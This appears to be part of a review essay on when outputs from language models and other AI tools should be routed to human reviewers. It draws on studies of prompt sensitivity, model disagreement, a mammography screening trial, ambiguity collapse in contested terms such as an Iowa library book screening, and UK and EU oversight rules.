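A developer may change a prompt, ask for reasoning or switch the output format without meaning to change which subtasks go to a human. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) tested how much such choices affect routing, using 1,200 questions that members of the British Parliament had put to the prime minister between 1997 and 2008. Human coders from the Comparative Agendas Project, which tracks political attention, had assigned each question one of 21 topics.

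Yorke had GPT-4o label the questions under eight configurations. The default prompt contained topic descriptions and six worked examples. Other configurations removed the examples, asked for reasoning before the label, mentioned the historical period or allowed a free-text answer. Accuracy against the human coding ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3% across the eight, but the labels for 24.3% of the questions changed with the configuration.

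The review rule flagged any answer scoring below 0.99. Under the default configuration, it flagged 36.0% of answers, and the remaining answers were 83.6% accurate, compared with 69.6% for all answers. Under the configuration that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the same threshold flagged only 0.9%, and the remaining answers were 68.7% accurate, almost the same as the full set. Across all eight configurations, the share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0% (about 11 to about 492 questions).

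About 126 labels that differed from the human coding would have gone out without review under the default configuration, compared with about 372 under step-by-step reasoning.

The score was the highest probability of any valid topic code at one selected token in the output. When the model writes its reasoning first, that token may come before the final label, so the score may not measure the model's confidence in its answer. The result therefore does not show that reasoning makes a model more confident. Yorke found a weakness in one way of extracting scores, and other ways might give steadier review rates.

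Even so, the council could easily make the same mistake. The pipeline would keep running at about the same overall accuracy while the queue for officers almost emptied, which a manager might take as good news. The council should recalibrate the threshold on labelled letters whenever it changes the prompt or output format, and investigate any sudden change in the review rate.

Some labels changed even with the same prompt. When Yorke ran the default configuration five times at temperature zero, pairs of runs disagreed on an average of 2.8% of labels, and 65 questions changed label at least once. In the earlier comparison, each alternative configuration had disagreed with the default on 5.0% to 11.6% of labels. The repeated runs came about five months later, and the model called "GPT-4o" may have changed in the meantime, so the difference between these rates may not be due only to the prompts.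 The experiment is also small for its purpose, covering only one old model and one task. Yorke originally ran 17 configurations but lost most of the data when someone deleted the cloud storage, and has usable results for only eight.

### Different models checking the same pages

A pipeline may also use one model to check what another has set aside. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (Möller, 2026) describes an audit of 56,198 pages from 84 websites of Germany's public health insurers. The audit looked for passages that a medical, legal or editorial specialist should review, such as outdated statements or promises of benefits that omit the conditions. Fixed rules and a cheap model sent 18,215 pages to a closer automated review and set aside the other 37,983.

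To test whether the pages set aside were safe to ignore, Möller sampled 300 of them, deliberately including more from the riskier kinds of content. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 100 as possibly needing review and rated 42 of those as serious, or "material". Because the sample favoured risky pages, these shares don't apply to all 37,983 pages, but they do suggest that "low priority" pages may still have problems.

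Two other models then judged 100 of the pages Gemini had judged. Kimi K2.6 referred 31 for material review and DeepSeek v4 Pro referred 7. A council that used one of these models for its spot-checks could therefore conclude that 31% or 7% of similar pages needed attention, depending on the model. No person judged the pages, so nobody knows which figure is closer to what specialists would say.

The number of people the council needs also depends on the number of referrals. Möller's audit referred 21,452 passages for human review, which would take about 3,600 hours at ten minutes each. In a separate test on 182 cases that the audit had flagged, two models chose the same one of three labels 75.8% of the time (a kappa of 0.53), leaving 44 disagreements for a person to resolve. Möller warns that agreement between models isn't enough to settle a case either, because both may rely on the same outdated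 information. Möller is developing a commercial audit service for these websites, but openly acknowledges in the paper what its tests leave unknown.

### When models agree with each other but not with people

When two models are both wrong on a yes-or-no question, they have given the same answer. Lyu and colleagues report how often this happened for each of Wayfair's rules:

| Rule | Both models differed from the human label |
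|---|---|
| The product is the main focus | 17.4% |
| Enough of the front is visible | 16.7% |
| The image is a clean photograph or realistic render | 14.5% |
| The product appears in a standard view | 14.0% |
| The image shows the correct set of items | 6.3% |
| Each of six objective rules, such as "no person" | 0.0% |

If the company had routed answers by whether the two models agreed, all of these answers would have taken the direct path. Every rule has the same yes-or-no format, but the failures occur on the rules that need judgment. One disputed photograph shows a table in a furnished room, where other objects make it hard to judge how much of the front is visible. Another shows what looks like three pieces of bedding, but the listing describes a two-piece set.

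The zero counts for joint failures on the objective rules look too low. Both models made some mistakes on these rules, and even if those mistakes had been unrelated, they would have coincided about eleven times in total on 1,405 photographs. Joint failures are probably rare, but a larger test would likely find some.

Each photograph has only one human label, so some of these joint failures may be cases where people would also disagree. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that human reviewers sometimes disagree about the subjective rules.

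Wayfair's ambiguity gate can still catch some of these photographs because it learned from human labels where both models tend to go wrong. Unlike resampling a model, the gate can send a photograph to a person even when both models would give the same answer with high confidence.

The council could train a similar gate to predict when two officers will disagree, using letters that pairs of officers had judged separately. Wayfair's router was trained on about 1,370 double failures, if these were as common in its training set as in its test set. If officers disagreed on 12% of letters, the council would need about 11,400 double-judged letters to collect as many disagreements. A gate might work with fewer, but one consultation with 1,000 letters would probably not be enough.

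Yorke's experiment contains the same kind of agreement. All eight configurations gave the same label to 908 questions, and for 191 of these (21%) the label differed from the human coding. Routing by unanimous agreement would send about a quarter of the questions to people, but not these 191. Since all eight configurations used the same model, their agreement is weak evidence that the label is right. In some of the 191 cases, the human coding may be wrong or the question may fit both topics.

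Two labels can both be reasonable for the same question. In March 2006, an MP urged the prime minister to help victims of domestic violence, saying that a local refuge was in serious financial trouble and that some women could become homeless. The human label is "Law and Crime". Five configurations assigned the same label, and the other three assigned "Social Welfare". Domestic violence is a crime, and a refuge in financial trouble is a welfare problem, but the format allows only one topic.

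Comparing configurations exposed this dispute. A single configuration might have given the same label every time, so nobody would have seen that another label was defensible. The council's topic step reduces this problem by allowing several labels per letter, so the care-home letter can count under both traffic and access to care.

Individual choices like this can change the overall results. Government Operations was the largest topic under five of Yorke's configurations, but International Affairs was the largest under the other three. If the council published a ranking of residents' concerns, the order could likewise depend on the wording of a prompt. An officer who spot-checked single letters might find every label defensible and miss this effect, but comparing the totals from two or three prompts would reveal it.

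### A randomised trial of routing

The strongest test of routing comes from breast screening and did not involve a language model. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared screening with AI against the usual practice in Sweden, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. An image-analysis program scored each woman's risk and assigned her images to one or two radiologists. It also helped the radiologists detect cancers. The trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to the two methods, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

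With AI routing, radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower and screening found 29% more cancers, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly received a negative result.

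The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which Gommers and colleagues define as cancers that screening missed and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). The difference, about 82 cancers versus 93, could be due to chance. The researchers showed, as they had set out to, that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse on this measure.

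This design avoids two weaknesses of the replayed tests. Radiologists read the images as part of their normal work, so the results include their mistakes, including any caused by the program's influence. A later diagnosis can also reveal a cancer that both the program and the radiologists missed at screening.

The trial still doesn't isolate the effect of routing, because the program both chose the number of readers and helped them find cancers. It also didn't test anything like the direct path, since at least one radiologist read every woman's images. The result therefore supports reducing two reviews to one for low-risk cases, but it is little evidence on whether one review can be reduced to none.

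Some of the council's subtasks have a later outcome like this. If a reply goes to the wrong postcode, the post office may return it, and the council can count returned letters as evidence of errors. No similar outcome will show whether the care-home objection was "reasonable". The writer may appeal, but the appeal panel will have to interpret the same word, and many people who disagree with a verdict never appeal. A randomised trial of this subtask could measure officers' time, the number of complaints and whether drafts change the verdicts, but someone would have to decide what a right verdict was before the trial could measure accuracy.

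### Stored cases and live operation

Only the mammography trial observed people working with a router. The audit of insurers' websites routed a full set of real pages but did not measure what specialists decided afterwards. Wayfair's task comes from the company's normal operations, but Lyu and colleagues tested their router on stored photographs.

| Study | What the researchers tested | Reviewers' decisions | Standard for a right answer |
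|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Routes for stored photographs | Assumed always right | One human label |
| Tavakoli and Zamani | Routes for stored search questions | Copied from stored ratings | Majority of crowd workers |
| *READY or Not* | Thresholds on saved runs | Assumed 90% right | Reference verdict |
| Yorke | Prompts and a threshold on stored questions | Not measured | Human topic label |
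| Möller | Routing of real web pages | Not measured | None |
| Gommers and colleagues | Live screening, with random assignment | Real radiologists | Later cancer diagnosis |

Replaying stored cases lets researchers test every rule on the same cases and try hundreds of thresholds without any new human review. They can also vary an assumption and see how much the results depend on it, as in the comparison of reviewers' accuracy. But a replay leaves out the queue that builds up when reviewers are busy and the influence of the model's answer on the person checking it. It also leaves out any changes staff may make to a rule halfway through.

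The council could fill part of this gap with a shadow run. For one consultation, officers would judge every letter without seeing the model's answers, while the pipeline recorded how it would have routed each one. A second officer would independently judge a random sample of the letters. Reviewing 1,000 letters at £4 each would cost £4,000, plus £4 for each second judgment, and the council would save nothing on that consultation.

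In return, it would learn how often the model's answers differed from officers' on the letters it would have left unreviewed. The pairs would show how often officers disagreed with each other on each path, which none of the replayed tests measured. If officers disagreed as often on the direct path as on the option path, the routing signal would not help find contested letters, no matter how well it found wrong postcodes.

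## Analyses and reported cases of contested questions treated as settled

Wayfair could compare its models' answers with existing human labels. Most organisations that ask a model a contested question have no such labels. The evidence about these organisations comes from philosophical analysis, court opinions and news reports. These sources help explain how a disputed question comes to look settled.

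### Ambiguity collapse

A model given a term with several legitimate meanings often has to pick one. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) calls this ambiguity collapse when the choice also bypasses the discussion in which people would otherwise have settled the meaning. It isn't ambiguity collapse if the council's officers debate "reasonable", agree on a meaning and write it into the prompt, because the model then only applies their choice. The definition also excludes words with one clearly correct sense in context, such as "bank" in a letter about a flooded river.

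The paper uses "ambiguity" for two problems that philosophers often separate. An ambiguous term has several distinct meanings, as "harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. A vague term has one meaning with an unclear boundary, like "tall", since no particular height makes a person tall. "Reasonable" is both ambiguous and vague. It could mean "describes a real hardship" or "answers the safety case". The council could remove the ambiguity by choosing the first meaning, but the term would still be vague, because officers would have to decide whether a four-minute detour is a hardship.

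Some disputes continue whatever definition is chosen. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie called certain concepts "essentially contested", and Gur-Arieh and colleagues apply the idea to words such as "democracy", "justice" and "fairness". These concepts get their meaning partly from continuing argument, so anyone who fixes a definition takes a side. By contrast, a theme park can set a minimum height for a ride without taking a position on what "tall" really means. "Reasonable" is closer to "fairness" than to "tall". The council can adopt a rule, but a carer and a road-safety campaigner may both keep disputing it with good arguments, so the council also needs a way for people to reopen it.

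Gur-Arieh and colleagues sort the possible harms into three levels:

- **Process:** People lose the thinking they would have done. Researchers who sort interviews into themes often put awkward passages aside and revise the themes later. If a model assigns every passage to a theme, they may never notice which passages were awkward.
- **Output:** The answer hides a choice. A manager who asks for the most "qualified" candidate may get one name without learning that the model favoured leadership over productivity.
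- **Ecosystem:** Many small choices add up. If a model labels posts as "toxic" for a dataset, later studies that treat the labels as true inherit its reading of the word.

The process-level harm can occur even when the model gives the verdict that officers would have reached, because the officers never had the discussion. Measuring accuracy would not detect this harm. The paper uses examples to argue that these harms exist but doesn't measure their size. It accepts that models often have to choose a meaning to be useful, and treats the choice as a problem only when one of the harms follows.

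The paper first proposes training that rewards a model for listing several readings or asking which one the user means. It also suggests that interfaces could show rival readings side by side and that tools could turn unstated choices into settings. For organisations that apply a written policy, it describes a pipeline in which a model judges each case under several paraphrases of the policy. If the verdicts differ, the case goes back to the people who write the policy. The council could copy this pipeline with little effort, but the pipeline would catch only the terms that the model reads differently when the wording changes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that agreement among models can be more troubling than disagreement, because it hides the dispute.

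They also suggest replacing the abstract definition with decided examples. The council would give the model one accepted letter and one rejected letter, and ask which one the new letter resembles more and why. An officer could then dispute the comparison, which is easier than disputing an unexplained "no".

### Nineteen library books

In 2023 Iowa passed a law against school library books with "descriptions or visual depictions of a sex act". Popular Science's *School district uses ChatGPT to help remove library books* (2023) describes how the Mason City district tried to comply. Bridgette Exman, the assistant superintendent, started with a list of commonly challenged books and dropped those challenged for reasons other than sexual content. For each remaining title that the district's libraries held, administrators asked ChatGPT whether the book contained "a description or depiction of a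 sex act". The district removed 19 books, including *Beloved* and *The Handmaid's Tale*.

Accounts differ on how many books the model screened. Gur-Arieh and colleagues write that it screened the whole catalogue, but Pendharkar (2023), in *An Iowa District Used AI to Figure Out Which Books to Ban*, reports almost 50 titles. According to the local radio station KIOW, Exman found 19 challenged books in the libraries and ran them through ChatGPT. If KIOW's account is right, the model answered yes to every title and the screening did not change the list.

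The prompt looked precise because it took its key words from the law and called for a yes-or-no answer. Exman told Popular Science that the law's "age-appropriate" standard was "pretty subjective" but that the sex-act filter was "more objective". The Gazette reported that state senator Ken Rozenboom said the wording "could not be more clear".

Iowa law defines a sex act, but schools still had to decide what counted as describing one. Another district, Urbandale, initially listed George Orwell's *1984* for removal. Des Moines found nothing on its shelves that broke the law, according to Ballotpedia (2025). Libraries hold different books, so these results don't prove that the districts read the law differently. Better evidence that the question was unsettled came in November 2023, when Iowa Public Radio (2023) reported that districts were unsure where investigators would draw the line. By then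 the state had proposed a rule, published by the Iowa Legislature, that a book may mention a sex act if it doesn't describe or depict it. Mason City had written its prompt months earlier, without this distinction.

Courts have also disagreed about the law. In 2025 a federal judge blocked its book restrictions and, Ballotpedia reports, blamed the law's vagueness for many of the removals. In April 2026 an appeals court lifted the block because it thought the challenge was unlikely to succeed, according to Little Village.

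Mason City used something close to the direct path. Exman compared some answers with her own knowledge of the books. A school librarian reviewed the final list and found no surprises, and the superintendent, Pat Hamilton, compared it with a review website run by parents. The librarian and the superintendent saw only the books already marked for removal, so they couldn't have caught any the model had wrongly cleared. Finding the list unsurprising also doesn't mean the librarian would have chosen the same books.

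This is an imperfect example of ambiguity collapse. The prompt contained only titles, so some answers may have been mistakes about what the books contain. ChatGPT's answers also varied. When Popular Science asked about "explicit or sexual scenes" instead, ChatGPT put only 4 of the 19 books in its explicit category, and it contradicted itself about *The Kite Runner*. Resampling and rewording the prompt would therefore have sent at least some of these books to human reviewers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the Bible as their borderline case, but KIOW reports that the law exempts religious texts.

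The district already had a procedure for contested books. After a written objection, the superintendent convenes a committee within two weeks, and the committee makes a recommendation within five school days of meeting. Nobody had filed an objection, and Hamilton told Pendharkar that keeping a book on a committee's advice could still have broken the law. But penalties didn't begin until January 2024, so the district had time to examine 50 books. Two librarians who read the relevant passages separately could have distinguished books that describe a sex act from books that only mention one. They probably couldn't have kept a book for its literary merit, because the law made no exception for it.

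### A trampoline and the meaning of "landscaping"

James Snell installed an in-ground trampoline with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden cap, and later faced a claim over an injury. His insurance covered "landscaping" but didn't define it. According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Should Artificial Intelligence Supply Plain Meaning?*, the trial court decided that the everyday meaning of the word excluded trampolines. On appeal, Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT, which gave the opposite answer, that installing one "can be considered part of landscaping".

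A question about ordinary meaning is partly factual. A survey could show what share of people would call this job landscaping. If 60% would, a plain "yes" leaves out the other 40%, and a judge still has to decide whether 60% is enough and whether homeowners' usage matters more than insurers'. Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that the query assumes one correct answer. They would have a judge compare several definitions and publicly justify choosing one.

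Newsom did something similar. The court decided the appeal on a ground that did not depend on the model's answer, although the headline of EDRM's *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case* (2024) suggests that the model affected the outcome. According to Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts*, Snell had told the insurer that the business did no "recreational or playground equipment construction". ABA Journal's *In concurrence confession, appeals judge says ChatGPT research 'less nutty' than feared* reports that Newsom described the experiment in a separate signed opinion and proposed models as "one aid to be used alongside dictionaries". The model's answer took neither the automated nor the human path, since it did not decide the appeal and any lawyer could read and challenge it. Further review would not have changed the result,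 but asking the model for rival definitions would have produced a more useful answer.

Judges also ask models easier questions. In an animal-cruelty case in Washington, D.C., Judge Joshua Deahl asked a model whether being left in a car for more than an hour in 98-degree heat would harm a dog. Most people would give the same answer, so the query is a reasonable check on a claim about common knowledge.

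### "Qualified" candidates and "hate speech"

Recruitment tools let an employer ask for "strong culture fit" or "top talent" and return a shortlist with scores. The scores make the request look measurable, but managers could disagree about whether productivity, teamwork or leadership matters most. Rejected candidates are effectively on the direct path, because nobody may read their applications. A manager who spot-checks only the shortlist will see plausible candidates and learn nothing about the rejected ones. Two managers could instead judge a random sample of all applications without seeing the scores. Gur-Arieh and colleagues base this example on what such tools offer and do not report an actual employer whose shortlist went wrong.

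Online platforms use models to decide whether posts count as "hate speech". Studies the paper cites found that models apply different implicit definitions, so choosing a model also means choosing a definition. Running a second model could expose this. In another experiment the paper describes, several models applied Anthropic's written principles to the same scenarios, and their answers differed on what counts as "humanity's benefit" in 85% of the scenarios. A router would have sent most of the scenarios to people, which is the right result if people would disagree about them too.

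### How often this happens

These cases show that an official can mistake a contested question for a precise one and act on a model's answer, but they don't show how often this happens, because reporters choose unusual stories. An official of the American Library Association told Pendharkar, for example, that Mason City was the first district to rely on AI for removing books. For each reported case, there may be many that nobody noticed, or many similar uses in which everyone would have agreed with the model.

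The conceptual argument also doesn't show what share of the terms in working prompts are contested. It explains only what people lose if a term is contested and nobody examines the model's choice. The measured rates of human-only disagreement come from datasets that researchers chose, so they don't show how common contested terms are in pipelines in use.

Someone could estimate the rate by drawing prompts at random from working pipelines and having several qualified people answer each one separately on real inputs. The 496 call sites that Weng and colleagues collected would be a good place to start. If 12 of 200 sampled prompts were contested, the true share among all such prompts would probably be between 3% and 10%, which is precise enough to tell whether the problem is rare or common.

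### Is one consistent reading fairer?

The strongest objection to worrying about ambiguity collapse is that institutions constantly have to settle meanings. A court asked whether an ambulance is a "vehicle" under a park's ban must answer. People who apply a standard case by case can also be unfair. If officers split 60/40 over the care-home letter and two neighbours send identical copies to randomly chosen officers, the neighbours get different verdicts 48% of the time, whereas a model that always answers "no" at least treats them alike.

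Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that models differ from institutions in three ways. Models are so cheap and available that one interpretation spreads across a huge number of decisions. People tend to treat a model's polished answer as final but may treat another person's as something to think about. Institutions usually follow recognisable procedures, with reasons, named authors and a chance to appeal.

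The point about scale is not an adequate reply to the objection. A statute also applies one reading to a huge number of cases, which is part of its purpose. Scale increases both the harm of a bad reading and the value of a good one. Whether the point about finality holds depends on the setting. Students in one of the earlier experiments accepted most of the flawed suggestions when they didn't have to give reasons, but Newsom treated ChatGPT's answer as one piece of evidence among several.

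The point about procedure is the best of the three, but it concerns how an organisation uses a model. A council could publish the model's reading of "reasonable", have a named official approve it and let residents appeal. Officers who each apply their own unrecorded understanding of the word lack these safeguards. So the reply is a reason to publish and approve a rule, whether a person or a model applies it to each letter.

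Even people may not provide fully "traceable reasoning." Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, examines the debate over whether people have a right to a human decision. Judges are sometimes unsure what they ought to do even when they know all the facts, which Cox calls normative uncertainty. Cox argues that judges who respond rationally to this uncertainty will often give explanations that don't fully match how they decided. An officer's written reason is still useful because residents can challenge it, but it may not fully record the officer's thinking.

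Cox also criticises the opposing view, that people are owed only a better decision from whichever source can provide it. That view depends on somebody knowing what "better" is or being able to pick a standard in advance. Picking one in advance ignores the stakes. Suppose an officer thinks rejecting the care-home objection is 60% likely to be right, but wrongly rejecting it would be ten times as bad as wrongly accepting it. Rejecting has an expected harm of 4 (0.4 × 10) and accepting has an expected harm of 0.6 (0.6 × 1), so the officer should accept. A program built to apply the more likely reading would reject every such letter.

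The council could write "if in doubt, accept" into the prompt, so this is an argument against settling on the more likely reading rather than against automation. Someone still has to judge how bad each mistake would be. Fairness to the two neighbours requires one rule for both letters, but a model doesn't have to choose it.

### Judgment inside precise tasks

Routing assumes that a designer can separate the contested parts of a job from the rest. A debate about using AI models for AI safety research challenges this assumption. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on the right answer, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. The distinction comes from Jan Leike, who works at Anthropic on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. A fuzzy task isn't always contested. For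 example, people can't easily state the rule for recognising a bus in a picture, but they agree on which pictures contain one.

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike concedes that Anthropic has made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite working on them for much of 2025. But he expects this to matter less than it might seem, because researchers have found ways to measure progress in many areas and spend only a small part of their time on decisions that depend on taste. He adds that models could make up for poor taste by trying many ideas, keeping the interesting results and repeating those experiments.

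Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, replied that fuzzy judgments can't be separated from the rest of a task and checked on their own. A model writing research software makes dozens of small choices, such as how to organise the code, what to plot and which patterns to report. Pfau concluded that every long "crisp" task is full of such judgments and that it's impractical for people to check them all. Closely related models may also make the same poor choices, in which case comparing them won't reveal the problem.

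Leike answered that most of these choices arguably don't matter much and that people will keep evaluating the important results for some time. Leike also agreed that shared errors are a worry and called fuzzy tasks one of the plan's biggest weak points.

The disagreement depends on how many small choices affect the result. If a long task involves 50 choices, and an informed person would object to each one 2% of the time, the chance of at least one objectionable choice is 64% ($1-0.98^{50}$). If only one objection in twenty would change the conclusion, the chance of a changed conclusion is about 5%. Pfau's worry fits the 64% figure and Leike's answer fits the 5% figure, but neither of them measured either quantity. Yorke's experiment with parliamentary questions offers a small test. The small choices sometimes swapped the order of the top two topics, but the same five topics came out on top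 under all eight configurations.

Pipelines made of short, fixed steps are easier to divide than the long tasks Pfau describes. Wayfair split its photograph check into eleven rules, and the failures its two models shared were on the rules that need judgment. The designers could see which rules needed most of the judgment and send those to people.

Splitting the work still leaves the designers to judge which rules to use, but they do this once, and a second person can review their choice. The results also have to be combined, which Wayfair does simply, by requiring a photograph to pass every rule. Bowkis and colleagues point out that combining evidence is harder when the pieces share assumptions, because several checks can then miss the same fault. Even if each check is clear-cut, someone has to judge how far the checks overlap.

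The council has the same problem when it turns 1,000 correct topic labels into a statement of what residents want. An officer must decide whether 200 copies of a campaign letter count once or 200 times. The pipeline should therefore route the summary as a separate subtask. Pfau's argument is much stronger for an agent that chooses its own steps over several hours, because nobody can list its subtasks in advance.

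### What UK and EU rules require

Yorke also analysed 37 policy documents as they stood in October 2026, 19 from UK public bodies and 18 from EU institutions. Under both sets, public bodies or their suppliers should test AI outputs before use, monitor them, retest after changes and have people review them where the stakes are high. Much of the UK material is guidance, while the EU's AI Act imposes legal duties for high-risk systems.

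| Subject | UK guidance | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a test | One illustrative threshold, with reviewers accepting more than 80% of sampled outputs | Suitable measures and thresholds, chosen in advance (Article 9) |
| Changing answers | Run the same prompt several times | Consistent performance, with no set measure of agreement (Article 9) |
| Human oversight | Send uncertain or sensitive outputs to trained reviewers, and test the handover | People can interpret outputs, notice anomalies, guard against over-reliance and override the system (Article 14) |
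| Reviewers | Able to intervene meaningfully | Competence, training, authority and support (Article 26) |

Article 14 covers how a system supports oversight, and Article 26 sets duties for the organisation that uses it, including suspending use when specified risks arise. A public body that builds a classifier on a model it bought may have both the supplier's duties and the user's. The Act's original timetable applied these articles to listed high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, so an employer would need to check which date applies.

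A public body could follow all of this and still miss a contested question. If reviewers accept any defensible verdict, a model could pass the 80% test with a perfect score, even on letters that would split the same reviewers 60/40. A competent reviewer with full authority to override the model may see no reason to do so. Yorke found that the documents don't consistently cover errors shared by several configurations, or how outputs are chosen for review. The analysis covers only the documents, so public bodies' actual practice may be better or worse.

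### Routing by stakes and accountability

These rules mostly base human review on the stakes, and some people would ignore output variability altogether. They think a person should decide whenever the outcome seriously affects someone and an official will have to answer for it, even if the model gives the same answer every time. The council would then send a refusal of a disabled parking permit to an officer and apply topic labels without review.

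This approach has practical advantages because the council knows the stakes before it runs a model, and the stakes don't change when a developer edits the prompt. In Yorke's experiment, prompt changes drastically altered how many answers the same confidence threshold sent to people. The council can also still identify the stakes of a question when models agree on the answer but people disagree.

The earlier cost rule supports the same conclusion for serious decisions. If an officer's time costs £4 and leaving officers out costs £50, the rule selects the option path when the chance that another officer would decide differently is above 8%, which a pilot can test. If leaving officers out costs £5,000, the threshold falls to 0.08%. The council would need about 3,700 double-blind checks without a single disagreement to show with 95% confidence that officers disagree less often than that. It will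 rarely have that many, so it should send such decisions to a person by default.

Stakes alone are a poor guide to how people should spend their time. An officer who must approve hundreds of serious but obvious decisions may stop reading them carefully. Also, a contested label that matters little on one letter can matter a great deal across 1,000 if the council uses the totals to set its budget. The council should assess the stakes of the whole batch as well as of each item.

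For minor decisions made in bulk, an officer doesn't always have to decide every item to maintain accountability. A named official can approve and publish the rule and answer for the results while the model applies it. Variation in the model's answers is still useful for finding letters that the rule doesn't cover, but it should only add human review to the minimum that the stakes require. If the verdict on the care-home letter only adds one to a tally, an approved definition of "reasonable" may be enough. If it decides whether the writer can drive through the closure to reach the care home, an officer should make the decision, even if the model has answered "no" all twenty times.
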